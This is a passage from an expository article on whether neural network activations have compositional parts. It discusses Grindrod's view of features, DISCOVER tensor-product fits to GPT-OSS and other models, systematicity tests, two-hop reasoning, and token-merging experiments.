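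Grindrod adds that a word's location in a particular space doesn't matter. Its representations in two spaces are alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, the meaning of "king" lies in the similarities among words, which each space records in its own way. This agrees with the finding in the second section that models share neighbours more than overall shape.

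Another possible explanation for the position of "king" is that its vector combines features such as masculine, royal and leader. Context would then add and remove features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose the feature ferocious and gain cuddly. On this explanation, the closeness of "king" to "queen" would be a by-product of their shared features, just as the distances between sentences in an earlier example resulted from adding the vectors for their parts.

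Grindrod argues by analogy that features need not be parts of an activation's meaning just because they add up to the activation. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild words by recombining them, but the columns would have no meanings. The analogy is fair on this point, but readable features, unlike the columns, respond to recognisable topics and change what the model writes.

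Grindrod's main evidence comes from examples of features. Only four features in Anthropic's 2023 dictionary are noticeably active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. The first carries nearly all of the word's meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2 included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and a programming keyword, none of which looks like a building block for other meanings. A dictionary of 34 million features also has far more entries than English has words, so nothing pushes it toward a small basic set.

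Fodor raised a related objection to definitions. If colour is part of the meaning of "red", another part should distinguish red from other colours. But anything that does this already picks out red, so colour adds nothing. The problem is harder for features because they vary in strength, and it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much royalty. Grindrod leaves this problem open.

Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words. Like words, features with similar content lie close together, so a holist can add them to the web, provided they are separate from one another. But there is a third direction between any two, so if every direction counted as a feature, the web would have infinitely many members. Grindrod replies that most of these directions have no meaning. We should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning,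 or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, even though the features for Keller and Goodall are neighbours in Claude 3 Sonnet.

This condition fits poorly with how features change when the dictionary changes size. If a larger autoencoder replaces the features "blue" and "square" with a single feature "blue square", the web's members depend on which dictionary the researcher chooses. The cluster that Clarke and colleagues found around "of" also directly contradicts the idea that nothing lies in between, since "many of" and "almost all of" lie between "some of" and "all of". Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", are continuous. But a holist may not need the condition, because a distance measure relates every pair of points in a continuous space without first dividing the space into separate members.

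More importantly, whether the activation for a whole sentence has parts is a separate question from whether features are parts of *word* meanings. Grindrod gives good reasons to doubt the latter, and a holist account of what fixes the meaning of "cat" remains possible. But Fodor denied that word meanings have parts while insisting that thoughts are built out of concepts. "Cat" could be a single unit with no definition and still be a constituent of the thought that cats chase dogs. So even if no feature helps define "king" or "growing", the activation for "cats chase dogs" could have constituents for the chaser, the action and the one chased.

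### What a network can do without a feature for it

Both sides of this dispute assume that features capture what a network represents. As Grindrod notes, Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that some features may be composites of others. More broadly, Smith criticized the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network works with is a direction in its activations and that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. The weaker claim that many concepts have directions has plenty of support, but finding more directions that people can understand does not show that the network works with nothing else.

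Listing the inputs where a state occurs may reveal nothing about its meaning, because the state may have meaning only within a procedure, as a binding tag does.

Another reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. In his 1970s example, a chess program tends to bring its queen out early, and a rival programmer remarks that the program thinks it should. No line of the program contains this advice. The tendency results from many other rules working together. A language model could likewise have a policy or a piece of knowledge that affects everything it writes but has no direction of its own, so no inventory of the model's features would include it, however large the inventory became.

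The compositional hypothesis is compatible with tacit rules. The tensor product code had a rule for exchanging subject and object that replaced the second and third columns. The activations before and after the exchange represent different sentences, but neither contains a feature for the rule, which is in the weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise held that a symbol machine's rules can be wired in, as long as the expressions the rules operate on are explicit.

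Tacit beliefs are a different case. Suppose a model never recommends keeping a snake and a mouse in the same cage, warns people who propose it, and explains why when asked, but has no activation that represents the proposition that snakes eat mice until someone raises the subject. If the model already believes this beforehand, the belief has no internal representation with parts, so its content can come only from its functional role, meaning what the model is disposed to do. This would be true even if the activation that appears once someone asks is a sum of features for snakes, eating and mice.

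## Replacing activations with a symbolic formula

A list of active features leaves out how the features are arranged. A researcher can instead begin with a guess about the arrangement, write a formula that builds vectors according to that guess, and see whether the network still works when the formula's vectors replace its own. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER. Its formula is the flexible version of the tensor product described earlier,

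h = W(f₁ ⊗ s₁ + f₂ ⊗ s₂ + …) + b,

where each f is the vector for a filler and each s is the vector for the slot it occupies.

The researcher first decides which fillers and slots each input has. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the slot vectors, W and b to bring h as close as possible to the network's real activations. Finally, the researcher replaces the real activation with h on inputs not used in the fitting and counts how often the network still gives the right answer. DISCOVER has to reproduce everything that the rest of the network needs, whereas a probe extracts one piece of information and can ignore the rest of the activation.

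### Reversing a list

The simplest example is a small recurrent network trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time. In this one, the encoder half compresses the list into a single activation of 64 numbers, and the decoder half writes the output from that activation alone. All ten copies of the network reversed every new list they were tested on, so the activation must record each letter and its place.

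The letters are the obvious fillers, but there are several ways to define the slots. McCoy and colleagues tried five, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-way (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
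| Neighbours | edge and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and edge |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

With two-way slots, the decoder produced the correct output at least 99.98 per cent of the time for every copy of the network. Right-to-left slots did nearly as well, while left-to-right slots and the scheme without order did poorly. This fits the task, because a reversed list starts with the original's last letter, and only counting from the right gives that letter the same slot whatever the list's length.

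The failure of left-to-right slots shows that the formula doesn't fit just any activations. With those slots, it implies that

h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z),

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. With right-to-left slots this equation need not hold, since Q is third from last in one list and second from last in the other. Nothing in the design of a recurrent network makes its activations obey either pattern.

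McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers, and three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving letters from the two ends of the list. With two-way slots, the average score was above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. The neighbour scheme always did worse, even though it has 729 slots and the two-way scheme has 21, so more slots do not guarantee a better fit. They also trained networks to alphabetize lists, a task where the original order is irrelevant, and the scheme without order worked reasonably well there.

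### Commands and early sentence embeddings

McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced DISCOVER in 2019 and used it on recurrent networks that rearranged strings of symbols. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to guess the slots by training a second network to assign each word to one of up to 50 slots in whatever way gave the best fit.

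The method was applied to a network that translates commands into actions, for example "jump opposite left" into turning left twice and jumping. The best hand-designed scheme reproduced 44 per cent of the network's correct outputs. The learned slots reproduced 94.83 per cent, and people could interpret many of them. One slot held only the word "and", and another appeared only in commands containing "after".

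The same method found little structure in four models that produced embeddings of ordinary English sentences. For one model, a formula without word order fitted slightly better than the learned slots, and for another the learned slots reduced the error by only about 7 per cent. Soulos and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of compositional structure in these embeddings. They noted that a model can do well on the tasks commonly used to train such embeddings without using word order, so training may have done little to make these models encode it. Training a model to predict the next word does more to encourage this.

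### The activation at a full stop

A language model has a separate activation for each token, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose where to look for a whole sentence. They chose the full stop because it is the first token that can carry information about every word before it. They studied five layers in each of seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with two clauses, passives or other variations.

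They first trained a separate decoder to write out the text from the full stop's activation. It reproduced every simple sentence word for word, usually more than 85 per cent of the lists, and usually more than half of the complex sentences. They then fitted the formula to the activations and gave its vectors to the same decoder, which had not been trained on them. With slots for subject, verb and object, the decoder again got every simple sentence right. With two-way slots, it did about as well on lists as it had with the real activations.

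So a single activation can record that the captain helped the baker and not the reverse. The binding tags described earlier can't do this, since they work only when each word has its own vector. However, the decoder was a new network, so its success does not show that the language models use the information at the full stop, or that they decode it the same way.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test how a language model itself uses its activations, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic with three numbers, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. Each prompt contained instructions and at least one solved example, followed by a new problem. They replaced the activations for the new problem at every token and in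 all 25 layers, then had GPT-OSS write its answer from the replacements.

They assumed that each token's activation contains that token and all the earlier ones in the problem. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" would then be a sum of contributions from "the", "spy" and "helped". Each slot recorded a word's grammatical position and the position of the token whose activation contained it, so "spy" had one slot in the activation at "helped" and another in the activation at "poet". In the other tasks, a slot recorded, for example, that a letter was second in the list called x.

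With these slots, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation contained only its own token did worse, which suggests that the activations combine information from several tokens.

The formula can't have solved the arithmetic problems by itself. For 7 + −6 * 3, it adds a contribution from each number, but no term depends on two numbers at once, so it can't multiply −6 by 3. GPT-OSS must have computed the product while writing the answer, using activations that encoded only the numbers, signs, operators and their positions.

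These results are limited to problems generated from templates, with slots that the researchers supplied from their own knowledge of grammar, Python and arithmetic. A short conventional program could solve every task perfectly. Nobody has a comparable list of slots for ordinary text, although learned slots like those of Soulos and colleagues might eventually provide one.

A good fit also doesn't show that the network encodes everything in the formula. If a network counted letters only from the left, two-way slots would still fit it perfectly, because the fitting could give the count from the right no effect. McCoy and colleagues used the same slots for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, though they think different layers probably encode different information. In five of the six tasks, the best scheme had more slots than its closest rival, but they argue that this doesn't explain its success, since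 larger schemes often did worse than smaller ones in the other experiments.

McCoy and colleagues describe the result as an interpretable equation. The slots and the way the contributions combine are interpretable, but W is less so. For GPT-OSS, W turns 5,000 products into 2,880 numbers, so it has 14.4 million entries in each layer. The score also measures how often the answers are correct rather than how often they match the network's own. GPT-OSS solved only 76 per cent of the syllogisms, so a replacement that solved the same share but made different mistakes would get the same score.

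### Editing one part at a time

If an activation is a sum of contributions, it should be possible to replace one of them and leave the others alone. Soulos and colleagues called this constituent surgery. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, one calculates

new activation = real activation of Q M Z − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third),

and then lets the network continue from the new activation. In their own experiments, replacing "opposite" with "around" in a command made the network produce the actions for the new command.

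Other interventions copy an activation from another text or average over many texts. Constituent surgery calculates the change from the fitted formula, so it doesn't need the activation of the sentence being imitated. McCoy and colleagues found that it worked almost perfectly on the letter lists and nearly as well on the language models' full stops. In GPT-OSS they tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and changed every activation that should contain the edited word. The average success rate was 90.3 per cent. The table shows the success rates for some of the edits, in per cent.

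| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Change which function a program calls | 95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving "clever" in "The spy helped the clever poet" should make GPT-OSS respond as though it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Most of the edits in the table did better than the average for all 31, so some of the others must have done considerably worse.

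The compositional hypothesis predicted that replacing "cats" with "horses" would change only the intended part of the answer, and these results are close to that. The edits that move words are especially informative because the same words are present before and after. GPT-OSS uses positions only when attention compares queries with keys and never adds them directly to the residual stream, so these edits must change information the model learned to write there rather than a built-in position label.

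McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own activation. This worked nearly as well when they replaced the word with another, but much less well when they moved the word. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in one activation and spread information about the arrangement across several.

### Filler-slot pairs left out of the fitting

All these results could still come from a pair code, in which "cats" as subject and "cats" as object have unrelated vectors. In the noun-list experiment, McCoy and colleagues gave each of the 300 nouns in the vocabulary a vector with 300 entries, which is enough for the formula to reproduce such a code exactly. Subtracting one contribution and adding another would also work with a pair code.

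To rule this out, they left certain pairs out of the fitting. For instance, the fitting data might never have A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, although all three letters appear in other places. They then tested the formula on the list A M C D Q W. If the network uses a pair code, the vector for A in first place can't be learned from A in other places. At best, the decoder could place M, Q and W correctly and would have to guess the order of the other three letters. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. With n missing pairs, the best possible score for a pair code is 1/n!, which is 50 per cent for two pairs and 0.8 per cent for five.

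For full stops in three language models, the formula scored between 86 and 90 per cent on texts with five missing pairs. For GPT-OSS, with two missing pairs, it scored 94 per cent on syllogisms and 100 per cent, after rounding, on the Python and grammar tasks, but only 43 per cent on arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues used these scores to adjust the fitting, but the final tests, which had different missing pairs, showed the same pattern. The formula scored well above the baseline for full stops in all seven models, except in some models' first layers, and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

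The adjustment was a penalty that encourages the formula to leave entries of its word and slot vectors unused, which in effect shortens the vectors. Without it, the three scores for full stops were all zero, because nothing pushes a formula with room for a separate vector for every pair toward a more compact solution. To check that the penalty was not itself producing the systematic structure, McCoy and colleagues built some networks with a tensor product code and others with a random vector for every pair. The formula, fitted in the same way, worked well for both on familiar pairs but extended to missing pairs only for the tensor product code. So the penalty does not create a systematic code in a network that lacks one.

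This is the best evidence in the study against a pure pair code. The formula can predict the vector for "doctor" as subject from sentences in which "doctor" is only the object, so the two vectors must be consistently related. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that this kind of relationship was missing between John-as-agent and John-as-patient. General similarity between words is not enough to explain the result, because the decoder has to output the exact word. The networks may still store some pairs separately as well. The test also doesn't show how a network behaves when it is given a new combination, because the network had seen these pairs in training and only the formula had not.

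Arithmetic may be an exception because there are so few digits. The data used for fitting excluded 1, 2 and 3 as the first number, 4, 5 and 6 as the second, and 7, 8 and 9 as the third, so only 0, 7, 8 and 9 occurred as both the first and the second. If the vectors for digits vary in more than four dimensions, four examples aren't enough to determine how a digit's contribution in one place relates to its contribution in the other. The other tasks had many more words or letters to learn from. If this explanation is right, the low score is compatible with both kinds of code.

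### Word order or sentence structure

The tests with missing pairs mostly used fixed templates. In the template for "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the subject is always the second word, so a slot for subjects and a slot for second words hold the same word. In complex sentences, the two slots can hold different words. For the activations at the full stops after these sentences, word positions counted from both ends fitted much better than slots based on syntax. McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because their decoder had to write the words in order, so they trained new decoders to write out a parse of the sentence instead, but word positions still fitted better.

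That weakens the case for *semantic* structure at the full stop. "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog was chased by the cat" describe the same event, but a code based on word positions puts "cat" second in one and seventh in the other. Such an activation has constituents, but they are arranged by word order, so who chased whom must still be computed in later layers. Slots based on syntax wouldn't fully solve this either, because "cat" is the subject of only the first sentence. None of the schemes tested on full stops had slots that identify who acts and who is acted upon regardless of grammar.

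The edits in GPT-OSS point the other way. McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move a word between the same two places in the text but between different places in the sentence structure. In one pair, the intended changes to GPT-OSS's answers were:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" to "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian"
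- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" to "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian"

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If the edits changed only word positions, each would work equally well on the other sentence. McCoy and colleagues found that the edit designed for a sentence worked at least 94 per cent of the time. The edit designed for the other sentence worked at most 7 per cent of the time with prepositional phrases, as in this example. With relative clauses, it worked between 0 and 61 per cent of the time.

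GPT-OSS's activations therefore record some information about which noun an adjective describes, which affects what the sentence means. But the experiment's tasks were to turn sentences into the passive and the present tense, so the model had to analyse their grammar. Slots based on word positions also came close to the best score on these tasks. The activations at the full stop may mainly record the wording, while those at individual words contain more of the grammar. No experiment has tested whether an active sentence and its passive version share slots for the participants.

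### When the formula works better than the network

For complex sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the real activations it had trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96 per cent of the sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the real activations.

McCoy and colleagues think that the real activations follow the formula only approximately. The decoder learns the general pattern from many examples and makes mistakes when an activation deviates too far from it. The formula, fitted to the same examples, reproduces the pattern without the deviations. For example, suppose the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" are (1, 2) and (2, −1), as before, and unbinding the subject from a real activation gives (1.6, 0.4). This is closer to "dogs", so the decoder would get a sentence about cats wrong. If the deviations cancel out over many sentences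 about cats, the fitted vector will be close to (1, 2) and the decoder will decode the formula's version correctly. Smolensky's limitivism, the idea that networks only approximate symbol systems, predicts this kind of imprecision.

However, part of the improvement may come from the formula restoring information that a real activation has lost, since the formula receives the correct words and positions as input. For example, if the activation at the full stop no longer recorded that the runner was polite, the formula would put "polite" back. The 25-point difference therefore doesn't show how much of the problem is imprecision and how much is lost information. But the formula is not a faithful copy of each activation, because a faithful copy would lead the decoder to make the same mistakes.

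### Explaining what other methods find

If activations have this structure, the same formula should predict what other methods find in them. Zhang and McCoy tested this on 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will call the chef". They fitted the formula to the activations at the full stop in three language models, and to whole-sentence embeddings from three other models. It accounted for 90 to 94 per cent of the variation in the embeddings but only 64 to 74 per cent in the language models' activations. The difference may arise because the language models were not trained specifically to represent a sentence at its full stop.

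The formula predicts that replacing a word in a given slot always changes the activation in the same way. If so, the vector for "the doctor will see the patient" minus the one for "the doctor will help the student" plus the one for "the lawyer will help the student" should equal the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient". Zhang and McCoy tested whether such sums identified the right sentence. Differences calculated from the formula did at least as well as differences between the models' own vectors.

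They also built linear probes from the formula without any further training. Each probe reverses W as well as possible, unbinds a slot and compares the result with the word vectors. In Google's EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probe identified the subject of a sentence correctly every time, and an ordinary trained probe did so 99.8 per cent of the time. In ModernBERT, the scores were 89.6 and 99.3 per cent.

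A sparse autoencoder built from the formula has 159 features: one for each of the 77 nouns as subject, one for each noun as object, and one for each of the five verbs. On average it reproduced 96 per cent of the variation among the activations, slightly less than trained autoencoders did. It has separate features for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object, but the formula calculates both from the same vector for "actor". Wattenberg and Viégas expected echo features to arise in this way.

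The noun vectors were again long enough to hold a separate code for each pairing of noun and slot. To test for this, Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to the embedding models using sentences in which seven nouns never appeared in the subject slot and seven others never appeared in the object slot. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation on sentences with the missing pairings, compared with 97 per cent on sentences without them. They did not repeat this test on the language models.

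Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another. The experiments used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Copying an activation from this prompt into one about an actor can make the model answer "linguist". Changes calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as real copies, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions. Some of that agreement comes from positions where neither the calculated change nor the real copy had any effect.

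The four successes are not independent, because all of these methods rely on linear structure, and a formula that captures the linear structure of the activations should reproduce much of what each method finds. The formula can also succeed where a linear probe fails. In one small recurrent network that reversed lists of six numbers, a trained linear probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time, but when Zhang and McCoy replaced the activation with the formula's vector, the decoder reversed 99.96 per cent of the lists correctly. The formula compressed 4,096 products into an activation of 256 numbers, so their contributions overlapped too much for a linear probe to separate, though the network's non-linear decoder could still use them.

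## Whether networks compute with the parts

When researchers edit one part of an activation in GPT-OSS, the model's answer usually changes to match, so later layers respond to that part. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematic thought requires an operation that treats every filler of a slot the same way, including fillers new to that slot. A formula fitted to activations can't reveal such an operation. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks actually multiply word vectors by slot vectors, and they compare their aim to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

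### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

A system behaves systematically if it can handle "the fish ate the octopus" whenever it can handle "the octopus ate the fish". Its representations are systematic if it uses the same parts and the same operations for both sentences. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, while most tests of neural networks measure behaviour.

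An animal or network can perform well on a task without a systematic method. Psychologists used to test whether animals understand sameness by showing them two identical items and having them choose another identical pair. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were, without comparing them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it became excellent at predicting the next turn. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and the transformer produced far fewer valid routes when they forced it to take detours.

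Poor performance is also ambiguous evidence about a network's representations, because they may be systematic even if the network fails at some other step. On COGS, a benchmark in which networks translate sentences into logical formulas, networks did poorly with new sentence structures. The same kinds of network did much better after other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made similar changes that preserved their meaning.

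Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 that tests of systematicity should depend on what the training data contained. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", a weakly systematic system can handle "Mary loves John", where each word is in a position it occupied in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle words in new positions.

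A pair code, which uses unrelated vectors for Mary as subject and Mary as object, is enough for weak systematicity, because the training sentences supply every vector the new sentence needs. Only strong systematicity requires a link between the two vectors. Vegner and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't test for strong systematicity. Researchers also can't confidently test a large language model for it, because they don't know which words appeared in which positions in its training text. The clearest experiments therefore use small networks trained for the purpose.

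### Separable subnetworks

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts in networks' weights instead of their activations. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each picture with a single template for the whole rule.

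For each trained network, they searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching". They then removed those weights and tested what remained. If the network used a template, the removal should harm both abilities equally. In many networks it harmed one more than the other, though the separation was seldom complete. They ran similar tests on a small BERT model, using subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "the house near the fields is on fire". Language models that were first trained on ordinary text showed the separation more consistently.

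Searching for weights is a kind of training, so it could assemble a subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. The removal test partly guards against this, because it measures what the rest of the network loses. A network can also pass these tests without keeping track of how parts are arranged, because "inside" and "touching" are joined by "and", and their order doesn't change the meaning.

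### Two steps or one

Some questions take two steps to answer. To find the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, one can first recall that Martin Scorsese directed it and then that Scorsese was born in 1942. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 tasks of this form, written as y = g(f(x)). Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input.

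Models often get each step of a two-step task right separately but give the wrong final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often this happened among the examples where a model could do both steps. For a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, the rate ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, it fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest. Models that write out their reasoning first also failed less often. The rate was 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and 49 per cent for GPT-4o, which answered directly. For two DeepSeek models, it was 31 per cent with reasoning and 41 per cent without. The prompts didn't name the relation between input and answer, so some failures may come from the model misreading the task.

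To see how the three-billion-parameter model reached its correct answers, they used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to rank every word in the vocabulary. Their score was the reciprocal of the best rank the intermediate answer reached in any layer, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1.

When the task was to translate an English word's opposite into Spanish, as in "bogus" to "auténtico", the English opposite ("authentic") showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name left no trace. Across all tasks, 82 per cent of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, which suggests two distinct routes to the answer. The trace differed even between similar tasks, such as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double". The strength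 of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model skips the intermediate step when its word vectors already relate the input to the final answer. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit a linear formula that turns the input's vector into the vector for the answer's first token, then tested it on the remaining examples. The better the formula worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer tended to be. The formula's accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the trace's strength between tasks (r² = 0.53).

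This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only about a dozen tasks. The formula's success was also measured by the angle between the predicted vector and the correct one, which favours tasks whose answers have similar vectors. If all birth years have nearly the same vector, a formula that always returned their average would score well without using the film. The logit lens can also miss a director whom the model represents in a form other than a name it could output. A second decoding method gave similar results, which makes such a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

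Even the route with an intermediate step may be less general than it appears. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and found signs that transformers have to learn each fact twice to answer them without writing out the steps. This is probably because the layers run in a fixed order. Once a model has worked out who Bob's mother is, it can't go back to an earlier layer to look up her boss, so a later layer must store that fact as well. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the mother's name becomes part of the text and passes through all the layers again.

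Learning every fact twice is wasteful, but it is much closer to composition than to memorising every answer. With 1,000 people and ten relations, there are 10,000 simple facts. Storing each one twice takes 20,000 entries, while storing the answer to every two-step question takes 100,000.

### A circuit for new combinations

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a small transformer applies a function to new arguments. Each problem defines its own symbols. For example, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the prompt shows that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the correct answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 such problems, the network solved 94 per cent of 2,000 problems whose combinations of symbols and functions had not occurred in training.

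The network solves the example in three steps:

1. It links each colour in "pink blue pink" to the symbol that produced it and copies that symbol's position in "B S D". Pink came from D, in third place, and blue came from B, in first place, so the pattern is third, first, third.
2. It links the colours to the symbols in the new question. Red now goes with first place, because A is first in "A S B", and blue goes with third place.
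3. It goes through the pattern and outputs the colour that goes with each place, which gives blue, red, blue.

Attention does all of this by matching positions, much like the binding tags in larger models. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the position information for A and B inside the network. The attention component that mainly selects the output then shifted its attention from red to blue, as predicted, while random shuffling had no such effect. The network's accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, because other components do the same job.

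This is a clear case of computing with parts. The same steps work for any symbols and colours, and they depend only on each symbol's position. However, the network doesn't seem to represent the function itself as a part. Probes trained on activations from every layer could not identify the function above chance. S has its effect only through the pattern of positions in the example.

The operation is also narrow. When Tang and colleagues put the function symbol first, as in "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. A larger version of the network, trained on functions with up to five arguments, developed a similar circuit, but nobody has shown that large language models use one.

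### Right parts, wrong whole

Tang's network is a simplified version of one that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2023. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small invented languages and must infer the rules of each new one from a few examples, without changing its weights. Their network was highly accurate, so they argued that an ordinary neural network can be systematic with the right practice.

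In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer, which scored 95.2 per cent on the standard test. They then compared the test's 200 languages with those used in training. Of the 200, 178 used the same combination of rule forms as some training language, and only one contained a form absent from training. The test languages were new mostly in which meanings they assigned to which symbols.

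When the forms of the rules changed, the transformer scored 95 per cent if familiar left-hand and right-hand sides appeared in new pairings. It scored far lower if a rule had a feature that no training language had, such as a third argument or a function symbol in an unfamiliar place. For most of these rules, the transformer and a recurrent network both scored between 13 and 45 per cent, although the prompts contained just as many examples of them. The transformer sometimes couldn't reproduce the examples in the prompt, but it also did poorly when it could.

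A more telling failure involved only familiar rules. Suppose f swaps its two arguments, g keeps them in order, and the rules group a query as (A f (B g C)) f D. Then A f (B g C) gives B C A, and the whole query gives D B C A. Using f in place of g would give D C B A. Willkomm and colleagues put examples of both rules in the prompt, along with both ways of combining two of them. The table shows the transformer's accuracy in per cent.

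| Query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three uses of f | 100 |
| f, g, f: inner part and last step, asked separately | 98.8 |
| f, g, f: the whole query | 0 |
| g, f, g: inner part and last step, asked separately | 100 |
| g, f, g: the whole query | 2.6 |

In about 80 per cent of the f, g, f queries, the transformer answered as though all three functions were f. The queries were no longer than those it was trained on, and it reproduced every example in the prompt, so neither length nor unfamiliar rules explain the result. A version that Lake and Baroni released made the same errors.

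Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures but has not learned rules that it can apply to each other's results. They tested only behaviour, so the network might still represent f and g separately and lose those representations when it combines the functions. Tang's circuit suggests one way this could happen, since it applies a single pattern of positions once and has no step for feeding the result into another function. Willkomm and colleagues also suggest that large language models may have the same problem, but their experiments don't show this. Large language models have had much more varied training than a network trained on invented languages with at most eight symbols per query.

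### Merging tokens into words and phrases

If a network treats a word or phrase as a unit, it should still work when one vector replaces the vectors for the unit's tokens. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tests this with Constituent-Aware Pooling. A model might split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". At a chosen layer, the method replaces the three activations with their average, their sum, the largest value of each entry, or the last activation alone. The remaining layers then run on the shorter sequence. Another version merges whole phrases identified by a parser.

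Aljaafari and colleagues merged the pieces of each word at different depths in four models. One task was to name a word from its definition, and they used only definitions that the model had answered correctly before merging. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on this task.

| Model and method | First layer | A quarter through | Three quarters through | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
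| GPT-2 Large, average | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3B, average | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, average | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, last activation only | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

Merging phrases also sharply reduced performance, especially when the task was to give a synonym or a more general word. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models assemble meanings across their whole depth rather than at any particular layer. They also report that larger models are more fragile, although the Llama models they tested showed the opposite pattern.

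A quarter of the way through Llama, attention has had several layers to gather a word's pieces at its last token, yet keeping only that token's activation ruins almost every answer. Keeping the average of the pieces' activations does far less damage, so the information is spread across the pieces.

That is weaker evidence against constituents than it may seem. Merging changes the length of the sequence and gives the next layer vectors unlike any it received in training, which could cause errors even in a model that treats phrases as units. Merging would also destroy structure like that provided by binding tags, which exists only while the words have separate activations. So a network can have constituents that this method misses because they don't survive merging.

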